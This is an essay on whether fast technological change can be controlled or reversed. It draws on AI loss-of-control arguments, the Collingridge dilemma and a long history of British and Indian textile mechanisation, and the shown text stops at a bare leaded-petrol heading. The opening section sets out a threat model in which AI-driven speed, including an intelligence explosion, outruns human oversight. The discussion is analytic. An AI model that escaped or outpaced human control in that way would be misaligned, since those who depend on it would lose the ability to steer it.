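# Rapid technological change: whether it can be controlled, reversed and steered

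## The argument from rapid change, and what control and reversal mean

Technological change is the invention of new techniques and their spread through an economy and a society. Its speed has varied widely. It took decades for machines to take over cotton spinning, while the crash in automated share trading on 6 May 2010 was over in less than an hour. The people affected by such changes have also had very different amounts of say in them. Historians, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about how far a society can steer a technology, which means deliberately changing the outcome it produces rather than accepting whatever outcome arrives.

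Progress in artificial intelligence has revived the disagreement. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities of AI systems could grow faster than society can keep up with. The 22 authors come from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Their warning is an instance of a more general claim that when a technology changes quickly and nobody directs the change, its dependents may be harmed. A technology's dependents are all the people whose livelihood, health or safety relies on a system it changes, whether or not they use the technology themselves. For example, a hand spinner who never touched a machine depended on the yarn trade, and a patient depends on a hospital that runs on software she will never see.

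### The argument in four steps

A compact version of the claim as it applies to AI is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki page that Katja Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-run prospects.) Reworded slightly, so that past technologies can bear on it, the argument runs:

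1. AI may bring very rapid change, in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. People need time to notice a change, understand it and choose a response.
3. So the faster the change, the less control people have over it.
4. Change that those affected do not control tends to go badly for them.

If all four hold, rapid change through AI is likely to go badly for those who depend on what it alters.

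AI Impacts illustrates the role of time with the stopping distance of a car. A driver who needs one second to react covers about 14 metres at 50 kilometres an hour before touching the brake, and about 28 metres at 100. Better brakes do not shorten that distance. A shorter version of the argument, one of ten in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, uses the game Tetris, in which blocks fall faster and faster and the player's moves get worse until the game ends. Tetris is perhaps the better comparison for a society, since the player loses control gradually and keeps making moves, though choices made with no time to think are little better than random.

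"Control" in this argument covers ordinary things: spotting a problem while it is small, preparing for one that has not arrived yet, changing course, and working out what is going on before acting. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, made a related point about AI in 2021. If little calendar time separates the first serious warning signs from the arrival of very capable systems, there is less time for the warnings to influence research and decisions.

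Speed itself can mean several things, and AI Impacts separates four of them:

- AI systems act much faster than the people whose work they take over.
- Developers produce new AI systems much faster than earlier inventors produced technologies of similar impact.
- AI systems produce other new technologies, such as weapons, much faster than people used to.
- Technological change alters society much faster than it did before.

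These need not go together. A trading program that reacts in a fraction of a second is fast in the first sense even if nobody updates it for ten years. A technology can also improve quickly in the laboratory but barely change society because few people have adopted it.

An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI, would be an extreme case of speed in the second sense. Chan and colleagues have in mind advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. They describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and this workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. Diminishing returns, scarce computing power, tasks that are hard to automate and long training runs all work against this loop. In September 2026, they judged that the productivity gains had not yet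 reached the level needed to start it, though newer systems were probably getting close.

The four steps need different kinds of support. The claim that AI may bring very rapid change is a forecast, which people debate using data about AI. It is close to a truism that people need time and lose control when they have less of it, but how much control they lose for a given increase in speed is still an open question. Only the claim that uncontrolled change tends to go badly for those affected rests on history. It asserts a tendency, so it needs historical cases, and AI Impacts offers none.

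AI Impacts also words that last step differently. In its version, people have almost no part in choosing the future, which is then likely to be bad by human standards. No past technology has put humanity as a whole in that position. In the historical cases, some people directed the change, or could have, while others had to live with it. These cases can therefore test only the broader wording in step 4, which is about the people affected. How far the results apply to AI is a separate question.

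Other versions of the argument have weaker conclusions. The undated essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* uses two premises: AI is likely to bring astoundingly rapid and dramatic change, and such change is difficult to steer precisely, especially when powerful parties want different things and the technology is very new. It concludes only that a bad outcome is possible. This conclusion is easier to defend because it requires no record of past harm, but it is also less informative. Showing that a bad outcome is likely would require examining how earlier changes turned out. One of the counterarguments that AI Impacts lists gives another reason to examine them: the argument from speed seems to support concern about a wide range of technologies, and it is unclear whether it identifies the ones that warrant concern.

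### Control, and why it is not the opposite of speed

Controllability is how far identifiable people or bodies can change a technology's pace, form or use while it spreads, without making sacrifices they would refuse. They must be identifiable because the claim that "society could have stopped it" is empty unless someone can name who would have stopped it. The limit on sacrifice matters because almost any change is possible without it. In 1950, for example, a government could in principle have closed every road to cars, but none would have done so.

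The definition is close to that of David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote on the social control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he judged controllability by how effectively, cheaply and promptly the wider society can redirect a technology's path. He distinguished this from corrigibility, which is how easily people can correct a specific error.

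Societies control technology mostly through institutions, the lasting rules and bodies, such as laws, regulators, courts, unions and treaties, that let people act together. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* divides the capacity to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, in a mixture that varies with the risk and the country. For example, a regulator with full legal authority may achieve very little if it has no engineers.

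A technology can also be controllable by some people but not by those who depend on it. For example, a railway company may be free to move a planned line a mile to the east while the villagers in its path have no say. Step 4 of the argument is about people in the villagers' position.

Speed is the amount of change in a month or a year. We cannot infer from it who controls the change or how quickly their controls take effect. A phone maker can send a faulty update to millions of handsets overnight and withdraw it the next morning, so a very fast change can also be very well controlled. Cars took decades to remake cities, and by the time their effects were plain, hardly anyone could alter those effects cheaply.

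People lose control when change outruns their response, and the speed of that response can vary too. Chan and colleagues give two examples. In computer security, attack and defence might both come to move at the speed of AI systems and so keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, ship and administer each vaccine. The same acceleration in design would therefore leave control roughly unchanged in computer security but badly erode it in biology.

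So step 3 of the argument holds when other things are equal, but real technologies differ greatly in other ways. When a fast change went badly, its speed may have been to blame, or people may have had no means of altering it at any speed. To tell which, we need to record separately, for each case, how fast the change came and who could have altered it.

### Three things to reverse

Reversibility is how fully and quickly people can restore an earlier state, and what they must give up to do so. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) is a doctoral thesis that draws on the history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. Bergen sets two conditions for calling a nuclear energy technology reversible. People must be able to stop its further development and deployment, and to undo its undesirable outcomes, which may be material, institutional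 or symbolic. In Bergen's account, both conditions can be met to different degrees, depending on the technology and its setting.

Nuclear power shows why control and reversal are separate questions. A country can decide to shut its reactors, but their long-lived waste remains a concern for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle, according to figures Bergen cites.

Reversal can apply to the knowledge of how to make a technology or get it to work, as well as to its use and the damage it does. Suppose a pupil discovers how to unlock the tablets that a school lends out, and within a week the whole class is playing games in lessons. The school can stop this quickly and at little expense by collecting the tablets on Friday and resetting them over the weekend. But thirty children still know the trick, and next year's class will hear of it. The school can close the loophole,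 which makes the knowledge useless for now, but it cannot make anyone forget. The damage is only partly reversible. Pupils can catch up on a missed exercise in an evening, but an exam they sat unprepared may stay on their record for good.

People who call a technology irreversible often have only one kind of reversal in mind, whether ending its use, repairing its damage or erasing the knowledge of how to make it. A ban can end a technology's use completely without repairing any of the damage, and a technology may go out of use even if that knowledge can't be erased.

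### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology also becomes harder to control over its life, a difficulty Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) reconstructs his argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harm only if they know that the harm exists or is coming and are able to change the technology to avoid it. Early on, they can change the technology but don't know about the harm. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", in Collingridge's words.

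His example was the motor car. In 1908 its makers and legislators could easily have changed its design and use, but they had no way to foresee smog, lead in petrol or what driving would do to social life. By the time he wrote, these effects were well known, but very little could be done about them cheaply.

The information half of the dilemma arises because a technology's effects depend on how it is used. A new technology is still changing, and many of its consequences appear only once people have built it in quantity, spread it and rearranged their lives around it. The power half comes from entrenchment, the growth of investments, habits and interests around a technology that makes changing it slow and costly. Collingridge stressed a technical reason for entrenchment, which is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological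 Risks* puts more weight on a political reason, which is that the firms and users who have gathered around the technology want it to continue. The two reasons reinforce each other, but they are separate obstacles, and a cheap substitute that removes the technical one may leave the political one in place.

Collingridge thought that trying to improve prediction would fail, even with better data. Standard decision theory describes decisions under risk, in which people list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, multiply that by the payoff an action would bring in that state, and choose the action with the highest total. Early in a technology's life, he argued, people decide under ignorance, which means they do not have this list. In 1908, for example, harm from leaded petrol was not on anyone's list, and refining the probabilities would not have put it there. Liebert and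 Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, quote his view that a technology's future depends on "a whole bundle of unknown factors".

The argument goes too far if it means that nobody can foresee a new technology's effects. Croy replies that ignorance comes in degrees, and that in 1990 people could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way, through known pollutants or known demands for energy, since even a disruptive invention involves the same chemical elements as before. On that account, harm is hardest to foresee when its mechanism is new, when it depends on how people and governments react, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. The power half of the argument, that control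 becomes difficult later, is also vague. Liebert and Schmidt observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, and without dates it is easy to decide afterwards that any failed control came late.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He spent much of his book on ways to keep technologies easy to correct.

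The dilemma, as he stated it, concerns the order of events but not their speed. To include speed, let *k* be the date at which people know enough about a harm to justify acting, *r* the time that a response takes, and *e* the date at which entrenchment makes the response too expensive. Control in time requires that *k* + *r* come before *e*. Faster spread brings *e* forward. It may also bring *k* forward, since more users produce evidence sooner, but it does not shorten the wait for a disease that takes twenty years to appear. And *r* depends on institutions, whose hearings, votes and lawsuits follow their own schedules. Legal scholars call this last difficulty the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

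### Base rates and reference classes

Whether uncontrolled change tends to go badly for dependents is partly a matter of counting. A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which a given outcome occurred. If 12 out of 40 rapid technological changes had harmed those who depended on what they altered, the base rate of harm would be 30 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

A base rate's reference class is the set of cases used to calculate it, and the choice of class can change the rate substantially. The class could be every major technology since 1760, only those that spread within a decade, or only those that spread that fast and that nobody was in a position to alter. A narrower class resembles the case of interest more closely but contains fewer cases, so a single case can shift the base rate by ten or twenty percentage points. The class also has to include rapid changes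 that harmed nobody, which are harder to find because people write less about them.

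## Mechanised textiles in Britain and India, about 1760 to 1860

Cloth-making has two main stages. Spinners draw out and twist loose fibres of cotton, wool or flax into yarn, and weavers interlace the yarn on a loom. In 1760 people in Britain did both by hand, mostly in their own homes. By 1860 machines made almost all British cotton yarn and cloth, and British merchants sold much of it in India, where millions of people still spun or wove by hand.

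Machines took over spinning a generation or more before they took over weaving. The change therefore came at different speeds for hand spinners and handloom weavers, though both lived under much the same laws.

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of the 1760s let one person work several spindles by turning a single wheel. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, drew the fibre out between rollers and ran on water power. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined the two methods. According to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, output per worker in spinning rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

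### Hand spinners

Spinning was probably the largest employment in Britain outside farming. Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, spun around 1770, nearly all of them women and children. His working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that up to 20 per cent of women and children were spinners. The historian Craig Muldrew had earlier estimated that there were more than a million spinners. Nobody counted them at the time, so historians work out how many people were needed to spin the known amount of yarn or fibre. Their estimates depend on how much a spinner produced in a week and how many spinners worked full time.

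Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected about 2,500 records of spinners' pay from account books, workhouses, pamphlets and other sources. The table gives their averages for the decades in which machines spread. The middle column is a day's pay divided by the daily cost of a "respectable" basket of goods for one adult, so a figure below 1 means a spinner could not support even herself at that standard.

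| Decade | Daily pay in pence | Pay relative to the basket | Pay relative to men's casual wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770s | 4.47 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 1780s | 3.21 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 1790s | 3.92 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 1800s | 3.66 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 1810s | 3.37 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The last row rests on only eight observations. Taken at face value, the figures show that spinners' money pay fell by a quarter between the 1770s and the 1810s, while the cost of the basket rose by almost three-quarters. Britain was at war with France for most of the later period and had several bad harvests, so rising prices account for much of the fall in what a day's spinning would buy. But men's casual wages rose by nearly 90 per cent over the same decades while spinners' pay fell, as one would expect in a trade that was losing its work to machines.

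Historians also disagree about how well spinners lived before mechanisation. The economic historian Robert Allen has long argued that their wages were high by the 1760s, which made the machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider found that most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day and that their pay did not jump before the inventions. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that little can be inferred from these data about the incentive to mechanise, and he offered new evidence for his own estimates. Humphries and Schneider answered that he had quietly dropped his highest figure, 12 pence a day, and that nobody knows how many spinners worked as hard as the one in his calculations. The two sides differ mostly over why the machines appeared, but if Allen is right, the spinners also had more to lose.

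Factory spinning paid perhaps twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, but few hand spinners could take it up. In a 2018 article, Humphries and Schneider explain that the early mills stood beside rivers in a few districts, while hand spinners lived all over the country, often with husbands who worked in other trades. There were also far too few factory jobs. At the 1851 census, less than 1 per cent of the population held factory jobs that the new machines had directly created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys.

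Schneider's most persuasive evidence compares the same places over time. Arthur Young, a writer on farming, toured England around 1770 and noted what work women could find. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, asked parishes a similar question. Young had found spinning in more than 40 per cent of the places that appear in both surveys, but by 1834 none of them reported any. Half had little or irregular work for women by then. Of all 1,563 parishes that replied to the commission, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none.

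The commission was investigating poverty, so parishes with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Arable farms were also hiring fewer people in these decades. Even so, a number of parishes named the loss of spinning unprompted.

Hand spinning declined over about fifty years from the 1780s, first in cotton and later in wool and flax. The decline was gradual, but in most villages no comparable work replaced spinning. Schneider thinks this loss was probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not regain its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

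### Handloom weavers

Cheap, plentiful machine-spun yarn at first made weavers prosperous. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that there were close to a quarter of a million of them at the peak, between about 1810 and 1820. In what historians call their golden age, from the 1790s to the end of the Napoleonic Wars, weavers sometimes earned two or three times as much as a labourer. By the middle of the nineteenth century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining weavers.

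The power loom took far longer to perfect than the spinning machines. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built one after a holiday in 1784, spent about £30,000 improving it and never made a profit from it. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. His loom passed the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute, while a good handloom weaver averaged about 65 over his working time.

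The early power loom was still profitable because factory owners could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women for less than a handloom weaver earned. A new machine for stiffening the yarn with flour paste also allowed one worker and an assistant to mind two looms. Later designs reached about 76 passes of the shuttle a minute in 1822, 100 by 1836 and 200 by 1860.

Allen argues that the handloom weavers' prosperity led to the development of the power loom, which then ended that prosperity. He calculates that, at the prices of 1800 to 1814, the looms in a 100-loom mill each needed to make 36 to 38 passes of the shuttle a minute to earn the 10 to 15 per cent return that investors expected. This is close to the speed Horrocks had achieved. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, hand-woven cloth would have been cheaper, and the power loom would have needed about 64 passes a minute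 to compete. Inventors might never have paid for so much extra development.

The Ulster linen industry is a test of this argument. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet weavers there still worked by hand in the 1840s because their labour was so cheap. Manufacturers adopted the power loom in the 1850s, after the Famine reduced the population and drove up wages.

The early twentieth-century statistician George Henry Wood estimated that British cotton had about 240,000 handloom weavers in both 1820 and 1830, and that the number then fell to roughly 123,000 in 1840, 43,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. The number of power looms rose from about 14,000 in 1820 to 100,000 in 1833 and 250,000 in 1850.

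Weavers' earnings fell well before their numbers did. They more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when there was still only one power loom for every seventeen handloom weavers, so machines cannot have caused most of the fall. Duncan Bythell, in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), blamed overcrowding. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and high pay had drawn in many more people than the trade could support once the wartime boom ended. Irish migrants and discharged soldiers also joined the trade. Bythell also thought the trade's final collapse was fairly quick, and that many weavers, especially young ones near the factory towns, found other work. Older men and those in isolated weaving villages did much worse.

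The slowness of the change was part of the problem for handloom weavers who stayed in the trade. Early power looms could not weave the finest or most elaborate cloths, so some hand work remained, at falling rates of pay, and parents kept teaching their children a trade that cost little to enter. A better power loom in 1803 would have been a greater shock, but it might have left fewer people in a declining trade.

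### Wages and the Engels' pause

Spinners and weavers could have lost badly while workers as a whole gained. The standard-of-living debate, over whether workers as a whole did gain, began during the industrial revolution. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845. On Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

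Allen attributes the pause indirectly to machines. New techniques increased the demand for mills, equipment and housing, which raised the return on capital. In his model only owners of property save, so profits had to grow before savings could pay for this investment. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Once investment had caught up with the new techniques, wages grew along with productivity.

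Every number in this account is disputed. The 12 per cent figure comes from Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts compares it with later series by Gregory Clark and by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and corrects Allen's figure for output.

| Measure, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
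| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |

Clark's series shows hardly any gap between wages and output to explain. It differs from Feinstein's mainly because Clark's new cost-of-living index rises less, so the same money wage buys more. Allen judges some components of Clark's index better than Feinstein's and others worse, and says that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He also points out that even Clark's series shows a pause in wage growth.

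Clark also estimates that the economy grew by only 29 per cent per person from 1760 to 1860, against an older estimate of 73 per cent. Allen attributes the lower figure partly to Clark's use of rents on new leases, which rose before average rents did during wartime inflation. This would make the country look too rich in 1801 and its later growth too small. Humphries and Weisdorf get a higher figure for a different reason. They used the pay of workers on yearly contracts, which includes any income workers gained by giving up leisure to work more days a year.

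Crafts raises a different objection, which is that Allen used the wrong prices to work out labour's share of national income. That share is the total wage bill divided by the value of output:

labour's share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*)

Here *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *Y* real output and *p* the price of output. Wages in the formula should be measured against the price of output, but Allen had to use wages measured against the cost of living. The price of output and the cost of living diverged because the cotton goods that Britain exported became much cheaper while food and rent did not. With the price of output in the formula, labour's share rises slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4 per cent. The share going to profits still rises, but at the expense of landlords.

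This correction weakens the claim that mill owners grew rich on income that would otherwise have gone to workers. It does not mean the workers were better off, because their living standards depended on the prices of things like bread and rent. Even on Crafts's figures, between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose 1.6 times as much as the purchasing power of earnings.

It is unclear how much of the slow growth in wages was due to machines. War and bad harvests raised food prices until 1815, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen thinks these may have been incidental because his model reproduces the slow growth without them. But the model's fit does not rule them out as causes, particularly when it has only a handful of reliable output figures to match.

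Population growth is probably the more important rival explanation. The population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, three times as fast as before. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts 2021) estimates that the pre-industrial economy could have supported growth of a little under 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling, and that the additional people would have reduced real wages in that economy by about 25 per cent. Real wages instead rose by 11.6 per cent, so Crafts suggests that slow wage growth may have been a good outcome. On this view, machines kept up the average worker's wages as the population grew, though not those of spinners in Suffolk.

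The wage averages also leave out, almost entirely, the women whose spinning work disappeared, because they measure the pay of people in work. If a father's real wage rose by a tenth but the mother lost her earnings, the family could easily have been poorer than before.

### Deaths and heights

Many workers moved to towns, where they were more likely to die young. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998), in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, estimated life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial cities at about 35 years in the 1820s and about 29 in the 1830s. The national average was around 41. At the start of the 1840s the statistician William Farr calculated life expectancy at about 25 years in Manchester, 26 in Liverpool and 45 in rural Surrey.

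Liverpool was a port with few cotton mills, which suggests that crowding and filthy water killed more people than machinery did. The mills still contributed to these deaths, because they drew people into Manchester and similar towns faster than anyone built sewers. In *Urbanization and mortality in Britain*, Romola Davenport (2020) also found that mortality worsened mainly among children aged one to four, and that it worsened outside cities as well. She points to a deadlier form of scarlet fever, which neither mill owners nor town councils could have prevented at the time.

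Adult height reflects food and illness in childhood, so historians use it to check wage data. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory (1990), in *Height, Health and History*, found that the average height of army recruits rose until about the generation born in the 1820s and then fell. Francesco Cinnirella (2008), in *Optimists or Pessimists?*, reworked the military records and found a decline that started in the eighteenth century.

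Both results depend on who enlisted. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz (2017) warned in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle* that when civilian jobs improve, taller and healthier men stop volunteering, so the average height of recruits can fall even when the population's does not. The height data are therefore weak evidence about the effects of machines, but they do make it hard to believe that ordinary families' living conditions improved as quickly as Clark's wages imply.

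### What spinners and weavers could do

People knew at the time that spinning machines were harming spinners. Crowds in Lancashire attacked the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing them because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the earliest proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire the same year, but Humphries and Schneider report that the government then did nothing.

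This case therefore does not fit the part of Collingridge's dilemma about early ignorance very well. People recognised the harm within about fifteen years of the jenny, when most wool and flax was still spun by hand. But the first to recognise it were poor women and their neighbours, who had no vote, and the people who could have acted saw cheap yarn as a national advantage.

Weavers were better organised and asked mainly for a legal minimum wage. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage bill, and soldiers broke up a large protest meeting in Manchester. Weavers around Glasgow tried the courts instead, since an old law allowed magistrates to fix wages. In 1812 the magistrates approved a list of rates, the employers refused to pay them, and about 40,000 looms stopped work. The authorities imprisoned the strike's leaders, and in 1813 Parliament repealed the magistrates' power to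 set wages, which could have helped the weavers.

The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned trade unions by making it a crime for workers to join together to seek higher pay or shorter hours. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824 and restored some limits on unions the following year. Workers still formed unions during the ban, often disguised as friendly societies that paid sickness benefits, but an employer could have their leaders jailed.

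The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 and signed their letters in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Only some of them were fighting a new technology. The Nottinghamshire stocking knitters, who began the movement, had used knitting frames for generations and smashed the frames of employers who cut pay rates or made shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers attacked machines that could do their job, and in Lancashire, crowds attacked mills with power looms.

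The government sent about 12,000 troops against machine-breakers, made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Breaking machines sometimes won higher pay for a while in Nottinghamshire, where employers had little to gain from the fight. In Lancashire, weavers destroyed more than 1,000 power looms in a few days in 1826, but owners soon replaced them.

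Poor relief was the only general protection for people who lost their work, and it became harsher just as handloom weaving entered its final decline. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 was meant to replace relief at home with the workhouse for able-bodied people. According to Humphries and Schneider, the new system could not replace the income from spinning, and its officials made only half-hearted attempts to help families move to the factory districts.

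Weavers kept petitioning, and a Commons committee took up their case in 1834 and 1835. It favoured regulating wages, but the House rejected the resulting bill. In 1841 a royal commission reported that it saw little remedy except for weavers to leave the trade.

Reformers had more success regulating the factories. Acts of 1802 and 1819 limited children's hours in cotton mills, but nobody enforced them properly. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week, and appointed four inspectors. An act of 1844 extended protection to women and required owners to fence off dangerous machinery, and another in 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day.

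Clark Nardinelli (1980) argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* that child labour in the mills was already declining and that the 1833 act only sped up the decline. Even so, these laws are the clearest British example of controlling the new technology. They changed how owners used the machines while the machines were still spreading, and the industry kept growing. The laws did not help handloom weavers, who worked at home and could not get enough work at rates they could live on.

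Britain also tried to keep other countries from acquiring the machines. The law forbade skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until the early 1840s. Samuel Slater, who had learned Arkwright's methods in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to America in 1789 having memorised the designs, and was soon running a spinning mill in Rhode Island. The bans may have delayed some foreign competitors, but they did not stop the knowledge from spreading abroad.

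### Whether political power decided who gained

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put this history at the centre of *Power and Progress* (2023), which also argues that societies can redirect innovation. Their paper *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) describes how the economist David Ricardo first expected machines to benefit everyone but changed his mind in 1821.

Their economic argument starts from the tasks workers do. A machine that takes over a task lowers the demand for the people who did it. Wages in general rise only if the technology also creates enough new tasks, or if cheaper goods lead other industries to hire. Even then, employers will share the gain only if workers have some bargaining power. In early industrial Britain, they argue, the machines mostly replaced people, and workers could neither vote nor lawfully form unions. Later in the century, railways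 and engineering created many new kinds of skilled work. Factory laws, legal unions and wider voting rights also gave workers more bargaining power, and wages grew.

The handling of petitions, strikes and riots fits this account well, and so does the spinners' pay. Humphries and Schneider describe Suffolk yarn masters who met once a year to fix a common rate, which spinners could only accept or refuse. The state could also have afforded compensation. In 1833 Parliament found £20 million to compensate slave owners for the end of slavery in most of the empire, but displaced spinners and weavers never received any similar payment.

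Evidence from economic history supports the claim about wages in general less well. If owners had used their power to keep the gains from workers, labour's share of national income should have fallen, and on Crafts's figures it did not. He also finds that productivity grew quite slowly before 1830, so there was less to share out than one might expect from the famous inventions. The timing also fits the claim poorly, because real wages began to rise around 1840, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867 and unions did not gain secure legal status until the 1870s. Allen can explain the rise by the accumulation of capital, without politics.

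Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that the Factory Acts and mass protest movements of the 1830s and 1840s came early enough to help raise wages. That is possible, but a ten-hour day for women and teenagers would not by itself have doubled wages over sixty years.

Their case is strongest on the narrower question of how hand workers were treated. Politics largely determined whether a hand spinner or a weaver received help and how much of the burden of the change fell on them, though it probably did not determine what the average worker earned in 1840.

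### India

India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth in the early eighteenth century. A widely used estimate by the historian Paul Bairoch puts India's share of world manufacturing output at about a quarter in 1750, under 10 per cent in 1860 and about 2 per cent in 1900. Much of that fall reflects the growth of factories elsewhere, so it does not prove that Indians were making less.

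In *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India*, David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson (2008) tried to separate the local causes from the foreign ones by comparing wages with the price of cloth. When weavers' wages rise relative to the price of cloth, hand production becomes less profitable and people leave it. This can happen because higher food prices push up money wages, or because foreign competition pushes down the price of cloth.

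They found that expensive food was the main cause of the Indian textile industry's decline between about 1760 and 1810. The Mughal Empire was breaking up, farming suffered from disorder and drought, and higher grain prices made Indian cloth more expensive to produce. Cheap goods from British mills became the main cause only after about 1810. By this account, India's export trade was in difficulty before the machines had much effect on it, although data on prices and wages in eighteenth-century India are sparse.

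Figures for lost employment are even less certain. Amiya Bagchi's *De-industrialization in India in the Nineteenth Century* (1976) compared a survey of part of Bihar from about 1810 with the 1901 census and found that the share of people who depended on industry had fallen from 18.6 to 8.5 per cent. Marika Vicziany (1979) objected that the early survey was a poor basis for the comparison. Many of the people in it were women who spun for part of the day, and part-time work also makes British spinners hard to count.

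Tirthankar Roy accepts that hand spinning collapsed but disputes that Indian handicrafts as a whole were destroyed. In *Traditional Industry in the Economy of Colonial India* (1999), he describes weavers who switched to cheap machine-made yarn, first from Britain and later also from Indian mills. They kept their customers for cloth that factories did not make well, such as saris with woven borders, and some adopted better looms. Handloom output was growing again in the early twentieth century.

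Most of this evidence comes from after 1860, and it leaves out the weavers who had given up in the 1830s. Still, it matches what happened in Britain and Ulster. Machine spinning replaced hand spinners but at first helped weavers, and hand weaving lasted longest where labour was cheap.

Colonial rule left Indian producers with even less influence than British ones. British weavers could at least petition a Parliament in their own country, which sometimes appointed a committee to hear them. Until the 1820s Britain charged heavy duties on Indian cloth, while British cottons entered India almost freely. The colonial government raised its import duties in 1859 because it needed revenue. Manchester manufacturers objected, and within three years the government cut the duties on cotton goods.

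It is harder to say how many livelihoods an Indian government could have saved. A tariff on British yarn would have protected spinners but harmed weavers, who needed that yarn to compete. The Ottoman Empire, which was not a colony, also lost most of its hand spinning to imported yarn, while many of its weavers stayed in work. But an 1838 treaty with Britain kept Ottoman import duties low, so its case does not show what a country free to set its own tariffs could have done.

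In the 1920s Mohandas Gandhi made hand spinning part of the campaign against British rule, and large numbers of Indians took it up. The technique was easy to bring back because people still knew how to make and use spinning wheels. But hand-spun yarn cost more than mill yarn, and the revival depended on political commitment and subsidy. Hand spinning never again provided a living for most of the people who would once have relied on it.

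## Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons, withdrawn after harm

Spinning machines stayed in use despite the harm to hand spinners, but governments eventually withdrew leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer who turned to chemistry, developed both at General Motors in the 1920s. Doctors warned about leaded petrol within two years of its going on sale, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments agreed on a treaty to cut them 13 years later.

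### Leaded petrol

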